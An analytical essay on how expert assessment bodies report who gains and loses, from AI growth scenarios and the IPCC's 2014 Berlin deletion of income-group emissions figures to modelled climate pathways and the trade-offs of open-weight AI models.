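
With AI, the same problem has come up first for benefits. In its chapter on the economy, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In middling forecasts, national output is 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In a large survey of economists and other forecasters, the median forecast for American productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2% a year.

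These figures are hard to compare, since some are for productivity and others for output. The United Nations panel also attributes the 1.2% to AI in its main text, but describes it in a footnote as general productivity growth, which would include gains unrelated to AI. More importantly, a government can't tell from any of these totals who would get the money.

The panel's most dramatic scenario does deal with this. If AI takes over all work, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) drops from around 60% toward zero. Suppose output goes from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 3%. Workers' income then falls from 60 to 30, and the income of those who own the machines, buildings and companies rises from 40 to 970. A report that the economy had grown tenfold would be accurate but would leave out the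 halving of wage income.

Whether this counts as progress overall depends on how many workers there are for each owner. Suppose for simplicity that workers own nothing and owners don't work. Under the logarithmic rule, an owner whose income rises about 24-fold gains 3.19 units of well-being, and a worker whose income halves loses 0.69. One owner's gain therefore outweighs the losses of four workers, but not of five. Total well-being would rise in a country with three workers for every owner and fall in one with nine.

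A tax of just over 3% on the owners' income would restore what the workers had lost, but a government can only tax income within its jurisdiction. If the workers are in the Philippines and the owners are in California, the two countries would have to negotiate compensation, as countries do for climate damage.

### Where the tenfold scenario comes from

The panel took the scenario from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task that humans can. The paper models work as a huge number of small tasks, with machines able to do more of them over time. As long as plenty of tasks need a person, labour is scarce and wages are high. Once few such tasks are left, workers compete with machines on the others, and their pay falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Investment in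 new machines can push wages back up by making workers scarcer relative to machines, so wages depend on how fast investment grows compared with automation.

The panel's tenfold figure looks like a rounded version of one of Korinek and Suh's examples, in which there is ten times as much capital as labour. In that example, output grows elevenfold, and wages drop by about 85% after machines have taken over roughly 83% of tasks. But most of the growth comes before the drop. By Korinek and Suh's formula, output has grown more than eightfold when wages peak, and until then workers get most of the benefit. After the drop, wages are back where they would have been without automation, and the labour share ends at about 9%.

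The fall toward zero fits a different exercise in the same paper. In its simulations, the labour share starts at 66%, and machines take over every task within either 20 years or five. The formula implies that wages end up nearly two-thirds below their starting level, and the labour share keeps shrinking as capital accumulates. The panel seems to have combined the growth from one exercise with the labour share from another. Its description is fair as a warning, but a government shouldn't treat it as a single worked-out forecast.

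Korinek and Suh also consider other outcomes. In one of their scenarios, wages and output both keep growing at roughly the pace usual in rich countries. In another, wages collapse after a burst of automation and start to recover after about nine years. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek sees the differences between the scenarios as a reason to keep economic policy adaptable. His JVI lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), suggest using "a slice of the extra" output to compensate workers.

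In the basic version of the model, though, there is nobody to compensate, because Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household loses some pay but gains much more from its investments, so it ends up richer. This standard simplification lets them study how income divides between wages and capital, but it can't show which people are worse off. They also extend the model to workers with different skills, and find that a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while automation sharply devalues most workers' labor. But working out who would lose overall also requires knowing who owns the capital.

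### Counting deaths instead of dollars

For catastrophic risks, an assessment body could avoid dollar values by reporting the expected number of deaths. It would multiply the number of people each possible outcome would kill by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. Each death would count equally, whether the person was rich or poor. This would have met the main objection raised in 1995.

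The problem returns when a government compares those deaths with money. Suppose that delaying a new AI model would prevent 1,000 expected deaths and cost the economy $1 billion. If the people at risk are in rich countries and officials value each life at $1.5 million, the delay is worth $1.5 billion, so they should delay. If the people are poor and officials value each life at $150,000, the delay is worth only $150 million.

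Even when the total counts deaths rather than money, it can mislead people about who bears the risk. Suppose experts expect a restriction on open-weight models to prevent 500 deaths from attacks but cause 300 because some clinics lose their diagnostic software. If the same people faced both dangers, they would probably welcome the restriction, which saves 200 lives on balance. But if most of the 500 live in rich countries and most of the 300 in poor ones, the restriction protects one group at the expense of another.

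Very different dangers can also have the same expected number of deaths. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 100 million both come to 100 expected deaths. A government could reasonably worry more about the second, because a society might never recover from it.

If a cheap safeguard makes everybody safer, an assessment body can recommend it without deciding whose safety matters most. When groups have opposing interests, the body can report the expected deaths for each group and who would benefit, and let governments apply their own weights. This requires reasonable estimates, and the UN panel found no reliable probability of losing control over AI.

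Comparing deaths between rich and poor would also be pointless if a catastrophe killed everyone, but people would still differ in how much they had gained from AI in return for the risk. A shareholder in an AI company might enjoy several very prosperous years first, while a farmer who had never used AI would face the same danger and gain almost nothing.

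## Reporting who holds what when governments object

An assessment body can avoid equity weights by reporting how much each group of countries emits, earns or owns, without combining the groups into one total, and letting readers interpret the figures. Counting tonnes of carbon dioxide doesn't require a theory of justice, but someone still has to decide how to group the countries, and governments care a great deal about which group they are put in.

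In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on limiting emissions. They argued for three days about whether the summary should sort countries by income, and on the last night they deleted every figure that did.

### A veto for every government

The philosopher John Broome, one of the summary's authors, describes the procedure in *A philosopher at the IPCC*. A screen showed the draft one sentence at a time. Delegates proposed changes, and the authors considered whether the full report supported them. Once nobody objected, the chair brought down a gavel and the sentence turned green. Delegations from 107 countries had five days to get through 30 pages.

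The authors could refuse any change that the full report didn't support, but any government could block a claim that the authors thought was true. The procedure therefore protects readers much better against false statements than against omissions.

Delegates had reason to use their veto because their governments were negotiating the climate agreement they hoped to conclude in Paris the following year, and anyone could quote the summary there. Broome complains that delegates treated the summary as a legal document. Some photographed the screen and took instructions from their governments by phone. Shortly before midnight on the fourth day, with three-quarters of the text still to go, one delegation persuaded the meeting to change "peaking in the first half of the century" to "peaking before 2050".

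Some of the scrutiny was more useful. One sentence in the draft said greenhouse gas concentrations would temporarily overshoot about 530 parts per million. Canada asked the authors to make clear that the concentration would rise *to* 530, not *by* 530, since a rise of that size would have roughly doubled the concentration. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks, describes the exchange in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

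### What governments deleted

Somebody had leaked the draft to the press, so outsiders could see what had been cut. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the two versions. The draft sorted countries into four income groups, from low to high. One graph showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, had risen so steeply since 2000 that by 2010 they nearly matched those of high-income countries. Another showed each group's emissions per person.

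| Subject | In the draft | In the approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions by income group | A steep rise in upper-middle-income countries between 2000 and 2010 | Deleted |
| Emissions per person by income group | A median of 13 tonnes in high-income countries and 1.4 in low-income ones | Deleted |
| Carbon dioxide by region | A figure | Deleted |
| Carbon dioxide by place of emission and by place of consumption | A figure comparing the two for each income group | Deleted |
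| The largest emitters | Ten countries with about 70% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry (in an earlier draft only) | Absent, though Germany asked for it |
| Emissions by gas and by economic sector | Figures | Kept |

The fourth row concerns trade. If a Chinese factory makes a washing machine for a family in France, one method assigns the emissions to China and the other to France.

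The deleted figures would have helped different sides. A rich country could have used the first graph to demand deep cuts from China. China could have replied that high-income countries still emitted much more per person, and that some of China's emissions came from making goods for people in those countries. The poorest countries lost evidence that they had contributed very little to the problem. Gupta (2014), an economist at the University of Delhi and one of the report's authors, called the summary "fairly anodyne" and complained that it contained nothing about inequality in emissions per person.

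Governments approved a sentence stating that the contribution of economic growth to rising emissions had "risen sharply", but readers of the summary could not tell whose economies had been growing.

### Sorting countries by income

The authors had defended their categories in a side meeting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they told delegates that income was widely used in research, that it mattered more for emissions than any other indicator they had assessed, and that using four groups was the best way to put similar countries together.

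Their critics replied that many other things affect emissions, that the categories came from the World Bank and had no place in climate policy, and that income doesn't "capture history". Saudi Arabia also put a more technical objection on record at the end of the meeting. The IPCC's official report of the session (2014) lists 12 other delegations with reservations about the income groups, several of which submitted almost the same statement. They argued that nobody can properly compare emissions across income groups when some countries move between groups over time and others don't, and that assigning each country permanently to one group would distort the results.

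They had a point. Suppose two countries are both poor in 2000 and emit 10 units each. By 2010, one has become much richer and emits 30, while the other is still poor and still emits 10.

| How the analyst sorts the countries | Low-income emissions, 2000 to 2010 | Upper-middle-income emissions, 2000 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| By income in 2000 | 20 to 40 | No countries in this group |
| By income in 2010 | 10 to 10 | 10 to 30 |
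| By income in each year | 20 to 10 | 0 to 30 |

Depending on the rule for grouping countries by income, the same measurements show that the emissions of low-income countries doubled, stayed the same or halved. If countries are grouped by their recent income, the upper-middle group will contain many that have just grown quickly. Fast growth usually raises emissions, so some of the steep rise in that group's emissions comes from the sorting.

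This is a good argument for printing the rule next to the graph, or for printing the graph twice, but a poor one for what Saudi Arabia wanted, which was to group countries by region or to divide them into developed and developing countries, as the 1992 climate treaty does. The treaty's grouping also doesn't change when countries' incomes do. Saudi Arabia was a high-income country by 2014, but the treaty put it in the same group as Chad. The authors warned that this division would hide the low-income countries, whose emissions were still small.

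So the authors' categories weren't neutral, if "neutral" means that no other reasonable choice would have given a different impression. But they had explained their choice, and the alternative their critics preferred had the same flaw and showed less.

### Who would have to cut

The objectors also worried about money and obligations. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries had binding targets. In 2011 governments agreed that the next agreement would apply to everyone, so they had to negotiate how much each country should do. Diego Pacheco, who led Bolivia's delegation, told reporters that if four income groups appeared in an authoritative IPCC document, industrialised countries could use them to reopen the question of who should bear the burden (Business Insider, *We're Probably Doomed On Climate Because Developed Countries Can't Stop Sniping*).

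This fear was reasonable, because a graph of the latest decade draws attention to China's new power stations and away from a century of coal burning in Britain and the United States. But the deleted material also covered the longer history. Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* that it showed the most industrialised countries had contributed most to climate change since the industrial revolution, which developing countries could have used in Paris.

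Some governments suggested a footnote explaining that the categories had no meaning outside the report, but others thought this was not enough. On the last day, the authors offered a compromise that kept roughly the same four groups but removed the word "income" from everything except a footnote on methods. Several countries refused that too.

The dispute didn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Saint Lucia, Madagascar and Mexico joined the United States and the European Union in expressing concern about the deletions. The Maldives and the Bahamas, which are among the countries most threatened by rising seas, sided with Saudi Arabia.

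Gupta cites newspaper reports that rich countries, including the United States, also removed language implying that they would have to write "big cheques" to developing countries. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's lead authors, watched governments cut almost 75% of the text on international cooperation. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) quotes him as writing that governments could agree only by removing whatever made any one of them uncomfortable.

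Eight years later, it was the United States that objected to a comparison of regional emissions, this time in a draft of the IPCC's 2022 report on limiting emissions. The draft compared North America, Europe, Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which had 15% of the world's people and 23% of its emissions, with Africa and southern Asia, which had 41% of the people and 17% of the emissions. Per person, the first group emitted nearly four times as much as the second. According to the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, the American delegation called the paragraph "a bit unusual" and argued that the two previous assessments hadn't gone into regional differences like this. The previous summary lacked such comparisons partly because governments had deleted them in Berlin, over American protests.

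### The ethics that survived

In Berlin, governments tended to accept ethics more easily than facts. The draft included several sentences on ethics, which Broome had helped to write. Governments couldn't agree on them in the main session, so a smaller group of delegates and authors spent three and a half days on one page, often working from eight in the morning until midnight, and it grew to three pages.

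The hardest question was whether to mention a right to development, as developing countries wanted. The delegates huddled in a corner and then offered the authors two versions, saying that developed countries would reject one and developing countries would reject the other. A delegate privately warned the authors not to stray far from his text, because his delegation was close to deleting the whole section. The authors pointed out that they would then no longer be authors of the summary and could tell the press whatever they liked. Deleting the section would also embarrass whoever did it, since the IPCC had made a show of including ethics.

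The delegates settled on a sentence saying that some efforts to cut emissions could undermine action on "the right to promote sustainable development". When the section came back to the main session at 1.20 on Friday morning, governments approved it within minutes and applauded.

Broome thinks the passages were "mauled" but "not entirely empty". In the published IPCC summary, governments accepted that climate policy involves value judgements, that "issues of equity, justice, and fairness arise", and that countries have contributed different amounts to climate change. They even approved a statement that some ethical theories call for equity weights, which economists have seldom used to compare how climate policies affect different people at the same time.

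That statement is more controversial than a graph of emissions, and further from plain fact. It was probably easier to approve because it doesn't identify anybody. Every delegate can agree that fairness matters and believe that it favours their own country. A graph with four labelled lines leaves less room for this. If governments had been trying to keep value judgements out of the summary, they would have cut the ethical statement rather than the graphs.

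### Deleting the directions

After removing the figures, governments had to decide what to do about references to them. The figures were still in the full report and its longer Technical Summary, which governments don't approve line by line. The authors proposed telling readers where to find them. Saudi Arabia objected and wanted to remove every reference to any part of the report that mentioned income groups.

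The Netherlands suggested a footnote recording its objection to the deletion and listing the missing figures. IPCC rules allow governments to register objections in footnotes, so this would have drawn attention to the figures. Broome thought it "a lovely idea", but it wasn't adopted. After a break at 4.15 in the morning, Brazil proposed adding a note to the relevant chapters of the full report, saying that income groups mattered scientifically but not necessarily for policy. That failed too, and Saudi Arabia got what it wanted.

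Removing the references is harder to defend than removing the figures. Governments that distrusted the income groups could reasonably refuse to endorse a graph that used them. But a reference wouldn't have committed those governments to anything, and removing it only made readers less likely to find what the scientists had written.

Broome concluded that the figures contained no scientific error and that governments had "censored" them "for political reasons only". The figures do seem free of scientific error, though the Saudi objection shows that they could have misled some readers. Broome also thought that the authors might have prevented the deletion by jointly threatening to withdraw their names, but nobody organised this at half past four in the morning, when some of them were half asleep around the conference room.

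### What governments got in return

In July 2014, three groups of the report's authors drew different lessons from Berlin in the journal *Science*. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, writing about how to categorise countries, argued that the climate can't stabilise unless both industrialised and emerging economies act, so it matters that readers can see the emissions of each. Victor objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. He would have preferred a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats, but couldn't imagine governments accepting one.

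Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed. They thought that complaining of government overreach and demanding more insulation for scientists showed a misunderstanding of how the summary works. According to an abstract of their article from SEI, the Stockholm research institute where Kartha worked, they wanted to keep government approval because it gives governments a sense of ownership and sets the IPCC apart from "any number of technical reports". They also wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier. Victor told Howard that this was "overly optimistic". Governments and experts had sent 38,000 comments on the drafts, and almost none gave any sign of the fight to come.

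Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the meeting, and Jan Minx, who led its technical staff, took a position between the two. They wanted scientists to act as mapmakers and leave the choice of route to politicians. Edenhofer denied that governments had taken over the summary and insisted that what remained was firmly based on science. But he warned in the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that the IPCC would become less relevant unless it found a way to present assessments of climate policy in summaries that governments approve.

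The case for ownership is stronger than the deletions suggest. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that the procedure makes governments active participants in the assessment. In Berlin, they approved some findings they plainly disliked. Saudi Arabia tried to remove the words "fossil fuels" from a sentence about the growth of emissions. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility", and the approved sentence attributes about 78% of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes. Several developing countries also objected, calling it prescriptive, to a statement that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2 °C involve cutting global emissions by 40% to 70% by 2050. They wanted it deleted, but it stayed in, and after that no government could easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists.

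Both of these findings are about the world as a whole. Governments were much less able to endorse findings about each other. They did not endorse the income figures, and Saudi Arabia and its allies formally declared that they would not consider themselves "bound" to use the categories. The full report kept the figures, but they carried less political weight than the findings in the summary.

The deletion probably mattered most to readers who had no other easy way to get the information. Negotiators from large countries have staff who can find emissions data in an afternoon, and *Science* published one of the missing charts within three months. An official in a small environment ministry who has time to read 30 pages but not 2,000 was more likely to miss the information.

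In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* described government approval as increasingly difficult because climate change has become so politicised. By then governments were in a standoff over the reports for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Government ownership of a report is less useful if governments can't agree on what the report should say.

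### What the AI panel could print

No government can delete text from the UN AI Panel's reports. The members could therefore publish the American and Chinese shares of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and call distribution the core question, without either country's approval.

The United Nations panel named companies as well as countries. It reported that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at each of several stages of making AI chips, and identified these companies as ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and NVIDIA in the United States. It found that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from private firms, and warned that this concentration could allow companies to charge high prices and governments to undermine democracy. The United States, China or any government that hosts one of these companies could have objected if the panel had needed everyone's consent, as was required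 in Berlin.

The panel's freedom also meant that nobody was there to question its wording. In the report's summary, the United States "accounts for" 75% of the computing power, while in the main text that computing power "was located in" the United States. A note under a graph refers to the American share of "global" AI computing capacity without mentioning the 500 largest known clusters.

These are three different claims. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia, its computing power can be counted as Malaysian because of where it is or American because of who owns it. Similarly, the emissions from making a washing machine in China for a buyer in France can be counted as either country's. A figure for the largest known clusters leaves out small clusters and any that companies or armies keep secret. An American or Chinese delegate would very likely have noticed these differences,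 out of self-interest, and made the panel choose which claim to make.

A delegate from a poorer country might have objected to the third category, "the rest of the world", which has the remaining 10%. It groups France and the United Arab Emirates with countries that have almost no computing power. The authors in Berlin made the same objection to dividing the world into developed and developing countries, saying that it makes the poorest invisible.

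The figures are still useful, because a country with 75% by one measure is unlikely to be a minor player by another. But the panel's freedom also makes its figures easier to ignore than those in Berlin, where a minister who disliked a figure had to send someone to argue about it overnight.

### Who the panel should be independent from

The panel's freedom resulted from a dispute between governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have a greater part in nominating the panel's experts and a loose formal link to the panel for guiding its administration and governance. The countries of the global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence" and largely got their way.

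Both sides had reasonable arguments. Developing countries had seen how few of their scientists took part in the early IPCC, and a body with no link to governments can overlook those governments with the least influence elsewhere. Rich countries could cite Berlin as an example of how governments use their influence over an assessment.

But the link that developing countries wanted was much weaker than a veto over the text. If governments had gone on to claim a veto, it might well have hurt developing countries most. Figures showing that a few firms in two countries control a technology are useful to a country asking for a share of it, and the United States or China would have had the strongest motive to delete them. The North's insistence on independence helped to produce a report that contains so much about the North's own advantages.

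Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Industry pays for much of the research on AI, and Oweke argues that this skews the research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. Yet four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, and some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

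One reason to include such people is that some members should probably understand how these companies work. The panel itself complains that developers of the most advanced models know things about them that outsiders don't. Four of the 40 members can't control a report that rests on broad consensus. They didn't keep the subject out, either. The panel printed a graph of how much Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle spend on equipment and buildings, and listed the dangers of concentrating so much power in a few firms.

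They could still have softened it, and outsiders can't tell. In Berlin, by contrast, reporters sat in the main hall, so anyone can look up which country wanted which words removed. The UN AI Panel says that no member is expected to endorse every point in its report, but it doesn't say who disagreed with what. The resolution that created the panel also didn't specify how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, the member governments decide these rules together, including those on conflicts of interest.

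The panel could borrow the Dutch idea from Berlin. If a member objects to a passage on market power, or to its removal, a footnote could record the objection and the member's name and employer. Members would stay independent of governments, and readers could judge whether the objection had more to do with the evidence or the employer.

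## Presenting options and scenarios without favouring anyone

Edenhofer's comparison of scientists to mapmakers depends on an idea many advisers share. If experts only describe the options and governments choose, the experts seem to have favoured nobody.

Suppose a city council asks engineers how to relieve a congested road. The engineers suggest widening it, digging a tunnel or charging a toll, and they describe each option accurately without recommending any. They don't mention a bus lane. The councillors are free to choose, but only among options designed for drivers. A councillor might think of a bus lane, but would have no estimate of its cost or how many people would use it.

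No list can include everything, so the engineers need a way to decide what goes on it. In climate assessment, much of that selection happens inside computer models.

### How a modelled pathway is built

The IPCC's pathways for cutting emissions come mostly from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and land use in one set of calculations. Researchers begin with a storyline about how population, incomes and technology will change. They add estimates of what each technology costs and set a limit, such as the total amount of carbon dioxide the world may emit. Most of the models then calculate the cheapest way to stay within the limit. The resulting pathway shows how much coal, wind power or forest each region would have in each decade. Research teams run the models, and the IPCC's authors collect the pathways, check them and sort them by how much warming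 they lead to.

This procedure helps explain the prominence of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The crops take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow, so the air ends up with less than before if the buried gas stays underground. In a model that includes this technology, the world can emit more now and remove the carbon dioxide later.

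Removing emissions later also looks cheap, because the models discount future costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50, and removing a tonne from the air in 55 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $200 counts as only about $14, so the cheapest pathway emits now and removes the tonne later. At 1%, it counts as about $116, so the cheapest pathway avoids the emissions today.

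The date set for a temperature limit also affects how much carbon removal a scenario includes. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, review criticisms of a field in which most of them work. They note that a limit for 2100 allows warming to exceed it earlier and then fall back, while a limit on peak warming reduces the need for carbon removal. By choosing a 2100 limit, researchers could therefore fill their pathways with bioenergy and carbon capture without deciding to favour these technologies.

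### From pathways into national plans

Many pathways in the IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2014, relied on large amounts of bioenergy with carbon capture. Critics such as the climate scientist Kevin Anderson objected that the technology was speculative. Some accused modellers of telling governments what they wanted to hear, that their targets were still achievable despite their failure to cut emissions. After 2015 the technology also appeared increasingly in national scenarios, including National Grid's 2021 scenarios for Britain's energy system.

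Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, use this episode to argue that pathways have a "world-making" power, meaning that they may help bring about the futures they describe. Sociologists call this performativity. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to take their money out. A pathway that relies heavily on carbon removal could likewise persuade officials to fund removal and investors to expect a market for it.

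In *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, Beck and Oomen (2021) argue that the IPCC, in mapping the options for climate mitigation, has narrowed them to a corridor by relying on integrated assessment models. Governments can choose freely within this corridor, but they can easily overlook options outside it that look too expensive or politically unrealistic in the models.

The order of events fits this account but doesn't prove it. A government that had promised to reach net zero might have turned to carbon removal anyway, since some emissions are very hard to eliminate. Pachauri and colleagues say many experts now think the world needs new removal technologies as well as deep near-term emissions cuts. A technology in a national scenario may also never get built.

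The range of modelled pathways has also widened. According to Resilience, an environmental website, criticism from campaigners and other experts led modellers to include pathways with low demand for energy and materials. One of the IPCC's four illustrative pathways in 2018 used no bioenergy with carbon capture. But the modellers added these pathways after people complained, so those who lacked the time or standing to complain had less influence over which pathways were included.

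### From "projected" to "requires"

One figure provides clearer evidence of a description turning into an instruction. In April 2022 the IPCC wrote in its summary on mitigation that greenhouse gas emissions "are projected to reduce by 43% by 2030" in modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C. That November, governments meeting at Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt said that limiting warming to 1.5 °C "requires" this reduction. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, found the same change of wording in the decisions of the 2021 and 2023 climate conferences.

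The 43% was the median of 97 pathways, so about half of them stayed within the target with smaller cuts by 2030, usually by doing more later. Excluding the highest and lowest 5%, the reductions ranged from 34% to 60%. The models didn't show that the world had to cut 43%, let alone that every country did.

The IPCC had tried to prevent this by stating in its summary that the pathways are neither predictions nor forecasts, and that most make no explicit assumptions about global equity. It added in a footnote that it "is neutral with regard to the assumptions underlying the scenarios". The IPCC is neutral in that it doesn't endorse the assumptions, but a median gives the most weight to whichever assumptions modellers use most often, and few people who quote a median also quote the footnote.

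Negotiators had their own reasons to prefer one number. It is much easier to agree on than a range, and it lets them postpone the question of who will make the cuts. In *Making warming worlds*, Livingston, Thoni and Beck (2024) studied a series of UN meetings between experts and governments about the long-term temperature goal, and found that the focus on numerical targets sidelined the question of who gains and who loses.

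### One carbon price for everyone

Pollitt, Mercure and colleagues made a different criticism in 2024, arguing that the IPCC has ended up prescribing a policy by trying not to. They think its scenarios suggest that a single global carbon price is enough, according to *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking*, a summary from New Economic Thinking, an institute whose founder was one of the co-authors.

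A modeller who doesn't want to choose among the policies of 195 governments can look for the cheapest way to cut emissions. In theory, that means charging every polluter in the world the same price per tonne, so that everyone makes the cuts that cost less than the price. Policies such as banning petrol cars or subsidising heat pumps instead then count as a waste of money in nearly all the models. The benchmark therefore favours a uniform carbon price, even though the modeller adopted it to avoid choosing a policy.

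The benchmark also affects who pays. Suppose two countries must together cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, and the cheapest way is to cut 30 million in the rich country and 70 million in the poor one, at an average cost of $25 a tonne. The rich country, with an economy of $100 billion, pays $750 million, or 0.75% of its income. The poor one, with an economy of $20 billion, pays $1.75 billion, or almost 9%. To make the burdens proportional to income without moving any of the cuts, the rich country would have to send the poor one about $1.3 billion.

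Modellers reply that a pathway shows where emissions cuts are cheapest, and that who should pay for them is a separate question. In an article in *Science*, Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues describe the investment pathways in the latest IPCC assessment as "agnostic about who should finance these", and then work out what each region's fair share would be. This is a good answer if rich countries transfer the money to poor ones. But estimates of the transfers range from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions, and governments have never agreed to transfers on that scale. If governments adopt the pathway without them, poor countries have to pay for the cuts that the models place there because they are cheapest.

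Pollitt's group overstates the case in one respect. According to the IPCC, only about half of its global scenarios assume that the world takes the cheapest options everywhere, while the others cover existing policies and different actions in different regions. The group also illustrates the alternative with a model that some of its members helped to develop.

They also say that officials rarely cite the mitigation report in policy documents and use IPCC reports more to justify climate action than to design it. This counts against the view that the pathways shape the world. Perhaps few officials read the pathways, but a headline number or a promising technology from them still becomes widely known.

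### The equity study

Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, looked at what the pathways would mean for different parts of the world. Research teams had submitted 2,425 scenarios, and the IPCC had accepted 1,202, of which 700 were roughly compatible with the Paris temperature goals. The study covered the 556 that divided the world into the same ten regions.

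Kanitkar and colleagues found that today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050 in all the scenarios they examined. Developed countries still burn more fossil fuel per person than developing ones. Kanitkar and Jayaraman add that when the warming limit is loosened from 1.5 °C to 2 °C, most of the extra room for emissions goes to developed countries.

In modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C, developing countries do most of the carbon removal. By Kanitkar and Jayaraman's figures, the world removes between 157 billion and 534 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before reaching net zero, depending on the model, and developing countries account for 65% to 84% of it. This includes removal through forests and other land use as well as carbon capture. Much of it needs land that could grow food, so more people are at risk of hunger in the stricter pathways.

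Whether these futures "perpetuate or aggravate" inequality, as charged, depends partly on how one measures it. In the 1.5 °C pathways, average income rises from about $3,000 in 2020 to $9,000 in 2050 in the poorest region, and from $55,000 to $72,000 in the richest. The ratio between them falls from about 18 to 8, which someone who cares about relative incomes would call progress, though incomes would still be far from equal. But the absolute gap grows from $52,000 to $63,000.

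Pachauri and colleagues defend the modellers. They note that the most commonly used storyline already assumes income inequality will fall about twice as fast as it has recently, so a pathway that shows an unequal world in 2050 may be realistic. Kanitkar and Jayaraman reply that the same pathways are wildly optimistic about technology, so the modellers seem to be realistic only about poverty.

The modellers concede that minimising cost is a normative choice that tends to push fairness aside, and that models minimise cost by default unless the storyline specifies otherwise. They also say that models can include fairness if somebody builds it in. This makes it harder to blame the omission on technical limits.

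The source of the pathways may also matter. Two models, one from Austria and one from Germany, produced 49% of the 556 scenarios. The Austrian institute also ran the database that everyone else used to submit theirs, which Kanitkar and Jayaraman see as a possible conflict of interest. To be accepted, a scenario had to come from a model, run to 2100 and cover energy and land use. A study that shared out emissions fairly but stopped in 2050 would not have qualified. Kanitkar and Jayaraman say only that there "may have been" such studies, so it isn't clear how many the rules excluded.

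They have also built their own scenarios, in which energy use per person converges by 2050 and each country stays within its fair share of what the world can still emit. For a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.7 °C, Germany would have to reach net zero by 2039, six years before its own target. These scenarios aren't neutral either, but readers can see which idea of fairness they use and replace it with another.

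The European Union's climate advisory board assessed the existing pathways in two steps. It compared their feasibility, then separately considered what would be fair given how much Europe had already emitted. It advised cutting net emissions to 90% to 95% below 1990 levels by 2040, a stricter target than the median pathway. The IPCC couldn't give that advice, but it could set out the same two steps and leave the judgment about fairness to governments.

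### Who gains and who loses from open models

AI assessments have no comparable collection of pathways, but they describe options. The release of open-weight models is probably the hardest option to describe evenly, because the facts about safety and the facts about who benefits support different conclusions.

| Group | If a developer releases a powerful model's weights | If the developer keeps them closed |
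|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Some customers leave for a free rival | They keep more customers and decide who gets access |
| Countries without their own laboratories | Local firms can adapt the model and keep their data at home, and nobody can cut them off | They rely on a foreign company for access, prices and safeguards |
| People exposed to misuse | Attackers can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | The developer can block some misuse, unless someone steals the weights |

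Many people belong to more than one group. A nurse in Tanzania might use a diagnostic tool that a local firm built on an open-weight model, and lose her savings to a scammer who used the same model to write messages in Swahili. Keeping models closed might protect her less than it protects an American. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits, such as paying by mobile phone.

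Other people bear the risks of open models but gain nothing from their openness. The panel notes that offenders can retrain open models on images of child sexual abuse. The children in those images had no say in whether a company released its model, and they may live in a country where hardly anyone uses it.

### Two accounts of the same trade-off

The UN AI Panel's table compares four kinds of model on misuse and outsiders' control, but has no row for who benefits. It shows readers that more open models offer less safety but more control, without identifying who loses that safety or gains that control.

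The panel's entries are also more absolute than the evidence supports. According to the panel, outsiders have no control over proprietary models, and developers of open ones have "almost none" over misuse. Bengio and colleagues instead list seven levels of access. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which gives them modest control. Developers of open-weight models can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and by one estimate this is ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards. They can also release a model in stages. The simplification therefore makes both sides look worse and doesn't obviously help either.

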